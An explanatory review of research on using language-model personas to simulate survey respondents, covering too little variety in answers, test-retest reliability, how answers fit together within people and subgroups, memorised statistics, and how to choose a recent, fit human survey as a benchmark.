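When each persona describes a particular person, a simulated population needs mostly the first kind of variety, because people tend to keep their opinions for a while. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) used an American survey in which participants answered the same policy questions twice, ten days apart. The participants moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1 percent of cases. Several common kinds of persona, run on Qwen3.8-27B, did so in 14.9 to 18.1 percent. A company that polled these simulated people before and after showing them an advertisement would see many of them change their minds even if the advertisement had no effect.

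If a prompt describes only "a Democrat", however, each run can stand for a different Democrat. Any variety must then come from differences between runs, which are fine as long as nobody treats two runs as the same person.

A simulation can have nearly the right overall spread even when the variety comes from the wrong source. In Bang and colleagues' study, the standard deviation among Qwen's simulated partisans within each party was 91 percent of the human one. The study then adjusted the answers to match the real distributions within each party and calculated *test–retest reliability*, the correlation between two rounds of answers. This equals the share of the total variance that lies between personas, so it would be 1 in the first simulation above and 0 in the second. Qwen's reliability was only 52 percent of the human figure, which suggests that much of its apparent variety was noise,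 although the adjustment may have added some of that noise. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B reached 98 percent of the human reliability, but its standard deviation within parties before the adjustment was only 56 percent of the human one.

High reliability doesn't prove that the differences between personas are realistic. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the choice of persona accounted for 92.3 percent of the variation in models' scores on an ADHD questionnaire, and repeated runs for 6.8 percent. But the researchers had written the personas to have strong, moderate or weak symptoms, so large differences between them were to be expected. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) is named after a fault in simulations, which is giving everyone roughly the average answer to each question. A simulation with this fault would also be very reliable if it gave the same answers in every run.

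Differences between personas can be of the wrong kind. Suchecki and Florès divided the variance in their simulated Europeans' answers into the part that the 31 persona attributes predicted and the rest. The table shows both as proportions of the total variance in the human answers.

| Source | Predicted from the persona | Not predicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
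| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Gemini's total of 0.87 is less reassuring than it looks, because most of it comes from a persona's attributes having too much influence on the answers. Answers vary too little among personas with similar profiles, and repeating the questions doesn't restore that variety. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini each question three times for 1,000 of the personas, the variation between runs was only 12 percent as large as the part of the human variance that the attributes don't predict.

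### How much variety is missing

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) showed early on how low variety can mislead researchers. In 2023, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer as 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies and rate social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every average was within one standard deviation of the human average, but the answers varied too little. The gap between partisans' ratings of their own party and the other party had a standard deviation of 16.1 in the model's answers and 31.4 in people's.

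Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a new survey would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting that this gap had grown since 2012. They got 129 from the real data but only 16 from the simulated data. The required number is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation cuts it to about a quarter. The rest of the error came from GPT-3.5 overstating the gap's growth as 12.5 points instead of 7.8. A researcher who trusted the simulation and surveyed 16 people would have had only about a 15 percent chance of detecting the real change.

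Models much newer than GPT-3.5 still have this problem. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) had six models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories, on a scale from 1 to 10, from profiles that included their income, work, financial health and views on various subjects. Within income groups, the standard deviation of people's own ratings averaged 2.17. For the models' predictions, it was between 0.86 and 1.02 for five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

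The models did better at showing which groups are more varied. Life satisfaction varies more among poorer people, and all six models reproduced this. Because the models' answers had too little spread overall, Powdthavee divided each income group's standard deviation by the average for the same source. The poorest group's standard deviation was 45 percent above average among real people and 58 percent above average in Claude's predictions. The models also correctly showed more variation among unemployed people than among those with jobs.

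This may be because poorer people's profiles differ more from one another in ways other than income. That seems likelier than the models applying a rule that poverty makes life satisfaction more varied. When Powdthavee removed income from 2,000 of the profiles, the pattern in Claude's predictions hardly changed. When he instead gave each person all ten income levels in turn, predicted satisfaction rose with income, but its relative spread did not steadily fall.

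A researcher could use such results to decide which groups to study more closely, but not to estimate how many people in them are very dissatisfied with life, because the models often got the size of these extremes wrong. Powdthavee also collected only one prediction per profile, so the study can't show how much of the remaining spread would be stable if someone asked the models again.

### Asking for the likeliest answer

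Powdthavee's prompt told the models to answer as the person "would most likely answer", and best guesses vary less than the things they predict. Two conventional statistical methods, which he trained on real answers to the same question, also produced too little spread.

The law of total variance shows how large this effect should be. An ideal best guess is the average answer for people with the same profile, so the guesses vary only as much as the profiles predict. In Suchecki and Florès's data, profiles predicted 19 percent of the variance in human answers, so ideal guesses would have 44 percent of the human standard deviation (√0.19 ≈ 0.44). Even a model that predicted these averages perfectly would lose more than half of the spread, because the researcher asked for one best answer. The models in that study varied more than ideal guesses would, because their answers differed too much from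 one profile to another.

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) had a model answer separately for each of 2,414 people from the World Values Survey, and compared the pooled answers with the distribution the model gave when asked for it directly. Entropy was 0.77 for the pooled answers and 1.46 for the direct estimate, so the model's separate answers varied less than the distribution it described. The comparison doesn't show which was closer to the truth. The gap tended to be larger in scenarios that had a single socially correct answer.

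### Training as a cause

Another proposed cause is the initial training on likely text, although an earlier example suggested that this training should preserve variety. Grief-Albert and colleagues provide a way to test this by comparing three post-trained models with their *base models*, the versions before post-training. If the initial training removed the variety, the base models should lack it too.

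The researchers gave the base models the start of an interview, in which the participant might say "I am a Democrat", followed by a survey question, and let them continue the text. They gave the post-trained models an equivalent instruction. Each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, for the public as a whole and for six groups, and another language model matched the answers to the survey's options. The researchers also asked each model to estimate the whole distribution of answers. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers. Giving every option an equal share would score 0.271.

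| Model | Separate answers, base | Separate answers, post-trained | Estimated distribution, base | Estimated distribution, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

When the models gave separate answers, the base model was closer to the real distribution than its post-trained version in all three pairs. The base models' answers also varied much more in wording. Two answers by a post-trained model had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in word pairs as two answers by its base model. This is strong evidence that post-training, rather than the initial training, is the main cause of the lack of variety.

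The result is weaker evidence that base models simulate people well. Their distances were about the same as those from giving every answer an equal share, and they beat equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat equal shares in 20 of 21 on a measure that penalizes near misses less, so they were not answering at random. The prompts also differed between the two kinds of model, and between 13 and 21 percent of the base models' answers were unusable. Developers don't release the base versions of their most capable models, so outsiders can't test whether the same holds for them.

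*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* traces the loss of diversity through the stages of post-training. The first stage trains the model on example answers. Averaged over 15 tasks, a version meant to reason at length lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity at this stage, while a version meant to answer directly lost 38 percent. The direct-answer version lost much of its remaining diversity in the next stage, which trains a model to favour answers that evaluators prefer. The tasks included mathematics and programming, where less diversity may be an improvement, so the percentages may not apply to opinions.

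Training on example answers also rewards a model for giving likely text a high probability. The researchers think the answers lost variety because the examples, which two other models had written, were too alike. If so, the same kind of training might preserve more variety with examples written by a wide range of people.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays a helpful assistant who is playing a Democrat, so all its Democrats resemble that assistant's idea of a Democrat. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training makes a model's choices less varied in general. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

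### Memorised statistics and unlearning

Some questions have a well-known official answer, which a model may repeat instead of answering as an ordinary person would. In the working paper *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*, Dalloul and Pfeifer examined this by comparing five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with three surveys about expected inflation. In the human surveys, 44 to 70 percent of answers were more than three percentage points from the most common one, but almost none of the simulated answers were (Pfeifer, *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?*, Towards Data Science, 2026).

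In the 2020 Survey of Consumer Expectations, people's answers about inflation ranged from about −25 to +27 percent, with a median of about 3. Llama 3 also had a median of about 3, but 92 percent of its simulated Americans gave exactly the same answer. More detailed personas did not help, and neither did telling the model to ignore later events or not to look up statistics. Dalloul and Pfeifer suspect that the models had memorised official inflation figures and published survey averages.

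They therefore tried to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, forget these figures, a process called *unlearning*. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training for the chosen texts, so the model gets worse at predicting them. The other, negative preference optimization, trains the model to treat them as undesirable answers. Both methods also included training on data from individual survey answers to keep the model otherwise capable. After unlearning with either method, 43 percent of the model's answers were more than three points from the most common one, compared with 44 percent in the human survey.

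The result fits the idea that memorised figures caused the problem, but it doesn't prove it. The individual survey answers used in training are varied, so the model may have learned the wider spread from them. An experiment with this training but without the forgetting would help settle the matter.

The right spread of answers also didn't guarantee that the right people held each view. In a second test, the gradient-ascent model gave the highest average inflation expectations to people with college degrees and high incomes, contrary to the human pattern. The other unlearned model barely distinguished between demographic groups, and its answers in this test were again too uniform. Both the spread of answers and the subgroup averages therefore need checking after unlearning.

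### What temperature and other prompts can repair

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to get more varied answers. In Bisbee and colleagues' tests, higher temperatures were strongly associated with more variance. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). If a model gives the four options in the first example probabilities of 85, 15, 0 and 0 percent at a temperature of 1, these become about 70, 30, 0 and 0 percent at a temperature of 2. The total variation distance falls from 0.45 to 0.30. The last two options stay at zero at any temperature, so the effective number of options can't rise above 2. If a model gives every option at least a small probability, it approaches the random model as the temperature rises.

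Raising the temperature also makes answers vary more between runs, but it doesn't create lasting differences between simulated people. Bang and colleagues report that raising it in Qwen reduced the personas' test–retest reliability from 52 to 34 percent of the human figure. Post-trained models can still give uniform answers at a high temperature, as they did at 1.5 in Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison. Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, don't let users change the temperature.

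Asking for variety in the prompt does not work much better. When Grief-Albert and colleagues told the post-trained models to "reflect the full range of American opinion", the answers for the public as a whole were still further from the real distribution than equal shares across the answer options would have been. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate method, in which a model wrote several claims about the question from the standpoint of each of a persona's traits, summarised where the claims conflicted, and then answered. The answers became more varied but not reliably more accurate, and on questions about gender, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 40 to 30 percent. For half of the questions, the claims supported the same side whatever the persona's traits. Asking for step-by-step reasoning alone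 made little difference.

Bang and colleagues instead randomly assigned each persona lasting traits, including a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values and, for many personas, views on certain issues that differed from their party's usual position. They also made each persona's answers more consistent and adjusted the results to match real surveys. With Qwen, these personas switched sides in 7.4 percent of cases, close to the 8.1 percent for humans. With Gemma, they switched in only 0.4 percent, so a setting that suits one model may not suit another. These traits are invented, so they reveal nothing about a particular person, even though they can make a simulated population more realistic.

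Distribution prompts avoid the problem of best guesses. In the comparison above, asking for percentages reduced the distance for the post-trained Olmo 3 32B from 0.427 to 0.185, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better still, at 0.142. The smallest post-trained model scored 0.285, slightly worse than giving every answer an equal share, so this method needs checking too. If the percentages are good, a researcher can draw simulated respondents from them and get about the right variety on each question, but can't learn from those draws how one person's answers to different questions are related.

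## Whether answers fit together in people and subgroups

A model can reproduce the share of people who give each answer even if none of its simulated people resembles a real one. Suppose that half of a group wants lower taxes and half wants lower public spending. The table shows three ways these opinions could overlap, in percent.

| Source | Wants both | Only lower taxes | Only lower spending | Neither |
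|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Mismatched model | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Independent model | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In every row, 50 percent want lower taxes and 50 percent want lower spending, so measures computed one question at a time don't differ between rows. But everyone in the real group wants both or neither, and nobody in the mismatched model does. These two rows differ in their *joint structure*, which is how each person's answers to different questions go together.

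*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) points out that someone must decide how to combine the answers to different questions before the percentages from distribution prompts can become a set of respondents. Drawing each answer separately produces the independent model. Asking each question in a new session has a similar effect, because only the facts in the persona prompt can then connect a simulated person's answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) notes that if many personas share the same short prompt, their answers to different questions pair up at random.

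### Comparing correlations

The usual test calculates the correlation between the answers to each pair of questions, once for people and once for the simulation, and compares the two sets of correlations. Ten questions give 45 pairs. In the table above, the correlation is 1 for the real people, −1 for the mismatched model and 0 for the independent one.

Bang and colleagues ran this test on three American surveys with between 622 and 1,284 participants. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the models' answers as in people's. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged follow a consistent ideology.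 By that standard, almost all of the simulated people were ideologues. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme of the three models, but it answered all the questions at once while the others answered them separately, which may have made its answers more consistent.

A correlation of the right size can also be misleading, because random variation between runs weakens correlations. If two lasting opinions have a correlation of 0.6 and each answer has a test–retest reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. That might match the human figure even though the simulated people's answers change from run to run. Bang and colleagues found that higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and invented life stories lowered the correlations mainly by adding this random variation. When they forced the same personas to answer consistently, the improvement disappeared. An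 auditor therefore needs to report reliability alongside the correlations.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, calculated correlations across groups instead of across people. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. The small model phi-3 answered each question 500 times per group, either with a persona prompt or as OpinionGPT, a version further trained for each group on Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. For each pair of questions with ordered answers, the researchers correlated the ten groups' average answers, then measured how well the pattern of simulated correlations matched the human one. Persona prompts scored 0.158 and OpinionGPT 0.090, compared with 0.999 for two random halves of the human sample and about 0 for shuffled averages. OpinionGPT had come closer to the share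 of people giving each answer on individual questions, so choosing a simulation by that measure would have meant choosing the one that matched the human correlations less well.

Results from one small 2024 model are weak evidence about current models. The score also can't detect the problem in the opening table. Kumagae and Kaneko proved that the score stays the same when the answers to each question are shuffled among the members of a group, because the group averages don't change. In their data, respondents whose answers they drew independently scored 0.994, compared with 0.995 for real half-samples. The score can show whether groups that value family more also respect authority more, but not whether the same individuals do both.

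### Combinations that never or always occur

An auditor can also list combinations of answers that occur among people but never in the simulation, or the reverse. For example, some people believe in God but not in heaven, while a model might simulate only people who believe in both or neither. If 3 percent of people hold a combination, only about 5 percent of random samples of 100 people will lack it, so its absence from a simulation of that size is a warning. This check works for only a few questions at a time, because ten questions with four options each allow more than a million complete sets of answers, most of which no survey will ever contain.

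Kumagae and Kaneko instead measure how close each real person is to the nearest simulated one. For yes-or-no questions, the distance between two people is the share of questions they answer differently. The *respondent coverage gap* is the distance within which 95 percent of real people have a simulated neighbour, divided by the corresponding distance for real neighbours. If these distances are 0.25 and 0.20, the gap is 1.25.

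The researchers drew 100 questions each from the American part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. Six models simulated 100 people for each of 1,333 groups, such as women in their thirties. Each prompt included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers, so the models could make the answers fit together. For comparison, the researchers drew answers to each question independently, based on the real share of people who gave each answer. They also used a *Gaussian copula*, a statistical method that reproduces these shares and the correlations between pairs of questions.

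| Source of the simulated people | Coverage gap, values survey | Coverage gap, election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six models, adjusted to the real shares | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Six models, unadjusted | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

Before adjustment, every model did worse than independent answers, which had the advantage of using the answer shares of the people in the test. After the researchers adjusted the models to the same shares, all six did slightly better than independent answers, so they capture some of how answers fit together. But they closed only 5 to 29 percent of the gap between independent answers and another sample of real people. The copula, which also had the advantage of using the test data, closed 64 to 75 percent.

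The models went wrong in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B's simulated people were unusually close to some real person, but many real people had no simulated person close to them, so the model was producing typical people and omitting the rest. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano and two others also produced people unlike anyone in the sample. Simulating more people narrowed the gaps only slowly. Three models still had gaps above 1 with 10,000 simulated people per group, and the trend suggests they would need half a million or more. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as independent answers on the election survey, but no model or setting matched the copula.

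### Whether questionnaire items group together

Psychologists measure traits such as work engagement with several questions whose answers should rise and fall together. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested whether they do in simulations. Its data came from 263 Lithuanian employees, who answered 68 questions about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. The researchers gave 37 models background facts about 100 of these employees, such as age, education and whether they were managers, and had the models fill in the whole questionnaire.

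An overall score from 0 to 1 combined the shares of answers, the correlations between items and three other comparisons. The best model, MiniMax-M3, scored 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 employees and 0.89 for the real answers of the same 100 people. The researchers also trained a classifier, which could tell even the best model's questionnaires from real ones. Given one real and one simulated questionnaire at random, it ranked them correctly at least 97 percent of the time for every model, but did no better than guessing for the copula.

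*Factor analysis* finds groups of items that vary together and gives each item a *loading*, which shows how strongly it belongs to a group. *Tucker's congruence coefficient* compares the loadings found in people (a) with those found in a model's answers (b):

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

A φ of 1 means the pattern is the same, and researchers commonly accept values of 0.85 or more. But φ can be high by chance. If two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 in people, and 0.6 and 0.8 in the model, their order is reversed and φ is still 0.96. The audit therefore shuffled the item labels 500 times to see how high φ would be by chance.

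| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

Engagement has the highest φ, but the evidence is strongest for performance, where the analysis produced no usable result for the seven remaining models. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) had a worse result with another questionnaire, whose four-part structure did not fit the simulated answers.

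The models also merged traits that people keep apart. In the average model, 67 percent of the pairs of related subscales overlapped too much by a standard test, compared with 33 percent in people. This matters when a simulation is used to look for causes. The researchers picked seven cases in which the human data showed no detectable effect of one trait on another through a third. The models' pooled answers showed a significant effect in four of them. A formula fitted to simulated employees to predict performance from attitudes and engagement was, on average, less accurate for real employees than predicting the same performance for everyone.

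### Changing one fact about a persona

The same audit used a *swap test* to find which facts about a persona influence its answers. The test changes one field of the persona prompt, such as "woman" to "man", keeps the rest the same and repeats the questionnaire. The researchers divided the average shift in answers by the standard deviation of real people's scores. If a swap moves answers by 0.4 points and real scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the shift is 0.5 standard deviations. It can then be compared directly with the difference between the real groups, measured in the same units.

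| Field changed | Average shift in the models | Average difference among real people | Scores with a significant human difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 | 7 of 12 |
| Higher or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0 of 12 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | None detected | 0 of 12 |

The human data support an effect of being a manager. The models reproduced its direction and typical size, but some of their errors were large. On a measure of effort beyond one's own duties, changing the job moved Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers by 1.38 standard deviations, more than twice the difference of 0.64 in the human data. The human data don't support an effect of gender, so the models' small reaction to it may be a stereotype.

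The human differences are less certain than they appear in the table. Only about 63 of the 263 employees were men, so each gender difference has a margin of error of roughly 0.28, too large to detect a real difference of 0.06. The education figure is based on only 15 people with secondary education. Managers also tend to differ from other employees in age and other ways, whereas the swap changes only the job. If age explains part of the 0.46 difference between real managers and other employees, a model that shifts its answers by 0.49 for the job alone overstates the job's effect.

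The choice of units can also change how large a shift looks. A common alternative to human standard deviations is to divide the average shift by how much the shift varies between personas, which makes a small but uniform shift look large. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6's shift in response to gender was 0.40, although its answers moved by only 0.10 human standard deviations.

### Whether subgroups add up

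*Structural consistency* means that a model's estimate for a whole group equals the average of its estimates for the subgroups, weighted by their sizes. Suppose that 55 percent of Black adults are women, and a model estimates that 70 percent of Black women and 60 percent of Black men favour a law. Its estimate for Black adults should be 0.55 × 70 + 0.45 × 60, or 65.5 percent. Real surveys always pass this test because the same people make up the subgroups and the total. A model answers each prompt separately, so it might give 80 percent for Black adults. The test requires data on the subgroups' sizes but not on their actual opinions. It is stricter than Neumann and colleagues' check, which any estimate between 60 and 70 percent would pass.

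In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) applied the test to GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, using questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants from a 2020 election survey. They started with no persona, then added sex, race, education and religion one at a time, which gave 395 subgroups at the finest level. With up to three traits, the most common answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When they added religion, the most common answer changed to one that would permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. About half of the real participants had chosen the first answer, and 23 percent had chosen the second.

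A researcher could therefore get a different leading opinion from the same model by dividing the population more finely. Religion alone may have caused the change, because Li and colleagues always added it last. The estimates for immigration were more consistent, but mostly because GPT-4 and the two larger Llamas gave nearly every subgroup the same answer, and identical answers are consistent however the population is divided.

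*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) later examined how models combine traits, comparing eight models with 15 Pew surveys. It reports that among real people, the effects of two traits roughly add up. For example, if women favour a law by 5 points more than average and Black adults by 10, Black women favour it by about 15. But in 75 to 82 percent of subgroups, one trait alone explained the simulated answers better than the sum of both. The models tended to ignore race and religion, the traits that mattered most among real people. In the abortion result, by contrast, religion seems to have mattered too much, so the problem may depend on the question.

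*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested 13 open models with Indian personas and found that only 3 percent of subgroups departed detectably from the sum of their traits' effects. This seems to suggest the opposite, but the test counts only departures too large to be chance, so it could have missed many smaller ones.

Subgroup estimates can add up to the right overall result and still misplace the differences between groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real answers to four questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust, for up to 687 groups defined by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The study's structure score measures whether the pairs of groups that differ most on a question are the same in the simulation as in the survey, with 1 for a perfect match in ranking and 0 for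 none. It does not measure how one person's answers fit together.

Across 164 combinations of model, question and way of asking, the median structure score was 0.06. The median accuracy was 0.83, where 1 means that every group's response distribution is exactly right. However, giving every group the survey's average distribution was at least as accurate in 157 of the 164 combinations. Making groups differ more did not help, since only one of nine unmodified cases with exaggerated differences had a structure score above 0.1. Further training on German or Mexican survey answers did not, on average, improve a score combining accuracy, structure and the amount of difference between groups. Because surveys of small groups are imprecise, a second human sample would also score below 1, and its score would be a fairer standard for judging the 0.06.

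### When overall shares are enough

Many users need only overall shares. A newspaper reporting how many people support one law, for example, can ignore joint structure, provided someone has checked the share itself. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that researchers can calibrate models to give unbiased estimates for a population even though individual answers remain hard to predict.

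The reply also works for averages over several questions, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In all three rows of the opening table, the average number of cuts people want is one out of two, but the share who want both is 50, 0 or 25 percent, depending on the row. If 60 percent of people favour one policy and 50 percent favour another, the share who favour both could be anything from 10 to 50 percent. The same problem affects a charity that counts how many people score above a cut-off on a loneliness questionnaire, or a company that selects customers by one answer to study another.

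Structural consistency matters even when a researcher wants only one overall share. If asking the model directly about all adults gives a different estimate from combining its subgroup estimates, the researcher needs outside evidence to choose between the two.

### Giving simulated people lasting differences

Bang and colleagues designed personas with lasting traits, which restore part of the joint structure. In one example, a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate change but noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. These departures from the party line weaken the correlations between issues without adding noise.

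The researchers compared methods at the same reliability, 90 percent of the human figure, so that noise wouldn't help any of them. With Qwen on a survey of 14 questions, the typical error in a correlation works out to about 0.17 for the new personas and 0.23 for the best alternative. Two samples of real people differed by about 0.12. The new personas had the lowest error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. They removed 18 to 66 percent of the amount by which the best alternative's error exceeded the difference between human samples. Replacing the new traits with hobbies and daily routines in the same format raised the error on Qwen, so the improvement didn't come from longer prompts.

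With GPT-6.1 Sol, the new personas did better when the researchers adjusted the answers only to the overall shares, but a simple reminder that real people often hold mixed views did better when they also adjusted the shares within each party. The model had applied each departure to every question on a topic, which made those answers too strongly correlated. The method also affects only the topics the prompt names.

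The new personas, whose correlations were more realistic, still reacted too strongly to messages. News stories that framed an issue in a certain way moved real participants' opinions on that issue by 0.10 standard deviations on average. They moved the opinions of ordinary Qwen personas by 0.64 and those of the new personas by 0.39 to 0.48.

*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) draws each simulated person's trait scores from a distribution with the same correlations as a real sample, then has a specially adapted model answer each question from those scores. The answers may still not correlate with each other as real people's answers do. The method also needs a human sample that has already completed a suitable questionnaire.

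## Checking the model against a current survey of the group

Nearly every test so far compares simulated answers with human ones, so it can be no more reliable than the survey that supplied the human answers. A poor survey can make a good model look inaccurate or a bad one look accurate. The second mistake is worse because nobody then looks for the error. An auditor should therefore examine the survey before the model.

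### What makes a survey a fit benchmark

The respondents have to be members of the group who answer about themselves. Caregivers can't answer for them, even experienced ones like those who questioned Persona-L about Down syndrome. The survey also has to define the group the same way the persona prompt does. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups. One of these papers used male, female and LGBTQ as its gender categories. A gay man fits two of them, but many surveys would record his gender and sexual orientation separately.

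An auditor who knows how a survey chose its sample can work out who could have been included and how likely that was. Pew's American Trends Panel consists of randomly selected American adults who answer surveys repeatedly. In January 2026, 8,512 (92 percent) of the 9,302 members sampled for one survey took part, according to Pew Research Center (2026). But the response rate is 3 percent if you include everyone who declined to join the panel or has since left it. Weighting can correct for these missing people only if they think like the respondents who share their age, education and other recorded traits. Random selection is still much better than nothing, because respondents did not choose the survey themselves.

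People choose to take part in an *opt-in* survey, often for a reward. Dimock (2026) writes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that such polls have multiplied, while rising costs have made high-quality polls relatively rarer. Opt-in polls attract *bogus respondents*, who make no effort to answer truthfully so that they can finish quickly and collect the reward. Dimock notes that these respondents particularly affect estimates for Hispanic adults and young people.

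Bogus respondents can distort a survey's results for a small group much more than its results overall. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 respondents are bogus and that 10 of them claim to belong to a group that makes up 2 percent of the population. The 950 genuine respondents include 19 members of the group, so about a third of the 29 apparent members are fake, compared with 5 percent of the whole sample.

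Some fake respondents are programs that use AI to fill in questionnaires, so an auditor could be comparing one language model with another, and close agreement might mean only that both make the same mistakes. Screening doesn't reliably solve the problem. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three methods, and one, matching respondents to lists of registered voters, increased the error by removing valid respondents. That method seems especially risky for groups with many young people or noncitizens, since fewer of them are registered.

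The survey and the simulation must also use the same wording and answer options. Suppose that 54 percent of a group favour a law, 36 percent oppose it and 10 percent don't know. If the persona prompt offers only "favour" and "oppose", even a perfect simulation will give about 60 and 40 percent, and the auditor will see errors of 6 and 4 points caused entirely by the missing option. Adding the option may not be enough. In an early test by the polling company Verasight, quoted by FlowingData, models almost never answered "don't know", although about 3 percent of people did. Verasight sells human survey panels, so it has a commercial interest in simulations doing badly, and its results here and below should be read with caution.

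The language of the interviews matters too. For a survey about AI, Pew Research Center (2026) included more Asian adults than their share of the population (an *oversample*) to estimate their opinions more precisely, then weighted them back to their true share in the national results. But it interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so the survey could serve as a benchmark for Asian Americans who speak English, not for those who speak only Vietnamese or Chinese.

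### Why the survey has to be recent

Opinions can change overnight. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece for campaign professionals, gives the example of a campaign manager who asks a model on the morning after a debate what undecided voters now think. A survey taken before the debate can't confirm the model's answer.

Slower changes in opinion also make an old survey misleading. If 55 percent of a group favoured a law in 2023 and 62 percent do now, a model that estimates 55 percent will match the 2023 survey but be 7 points too low, and a model that correctly estimates 62 percent will look wrong.

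Even where opinion has not changed, a model may have memorised the published results. Dalloul and Pfeifer suspected that models that repeated official inflation figures had done this. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* points out that a test can't separate skill from memory if the model may have read about the outcomes in training.

The same doubt applies to some of the best-known results for digital twins. Toubia (2025) describes a study that built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. On the General Social Survey, the twins predicted people's answers 85 percent as accurately as those people repeated their own earlier answers. In a second study, twins of over 2,000 people, built from answers to more than 500 questions, got 72 percent of held-back answers right. That was 88 percent of the human level, which implies that people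 gave the same answer about 82 percent of the time. Toubia objects that the first study's data are not public and that outsiders can't tell how far the interviews already covered the test questions. Memorized survey results could also have helped, because General Social Survey results go back decades and a model trained on them could guess the usual answer with little information about a particular person.

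Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports some evidence that fits this suspicion. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by up to 12.8 points, and giving it live news did not help. However, the questions pollsters ask most often also tend to be the ones that party identification predicts best, so they may be easier to get right. To separate the two explanations, an auditor could rerun a question with a long published record in a new survey. If opinion has shifted and the model still gives the old figure, it is probably repeating figures from its training data.

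A survey therefore counts as recent only if its fieldwork took place after the model's training data end and its results were still unpublished when the simulation ran. The second condition matters most for models that can search the web. An older survey can still catch failures, as long as the prompt names the year. If a model could have had access to the results and still gets them wrong, there is little reason to trust it on questions it has never seen.

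Verasight's Senate test met both conditions. Five weeks before the November 2026 elections, the researchers drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states with competitive races and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimate how each persona would vote. They later compared the forecasts with preliminary election results.

| Forecast | Typical error in the margin | Average lean towards Republicans | Winners called correctly |
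|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated voters | 8.3 points | 5.7 points | 9 of 14 |
| Polling averages from the same day | 6.4 points | 3.8 points | 10 of 14 |

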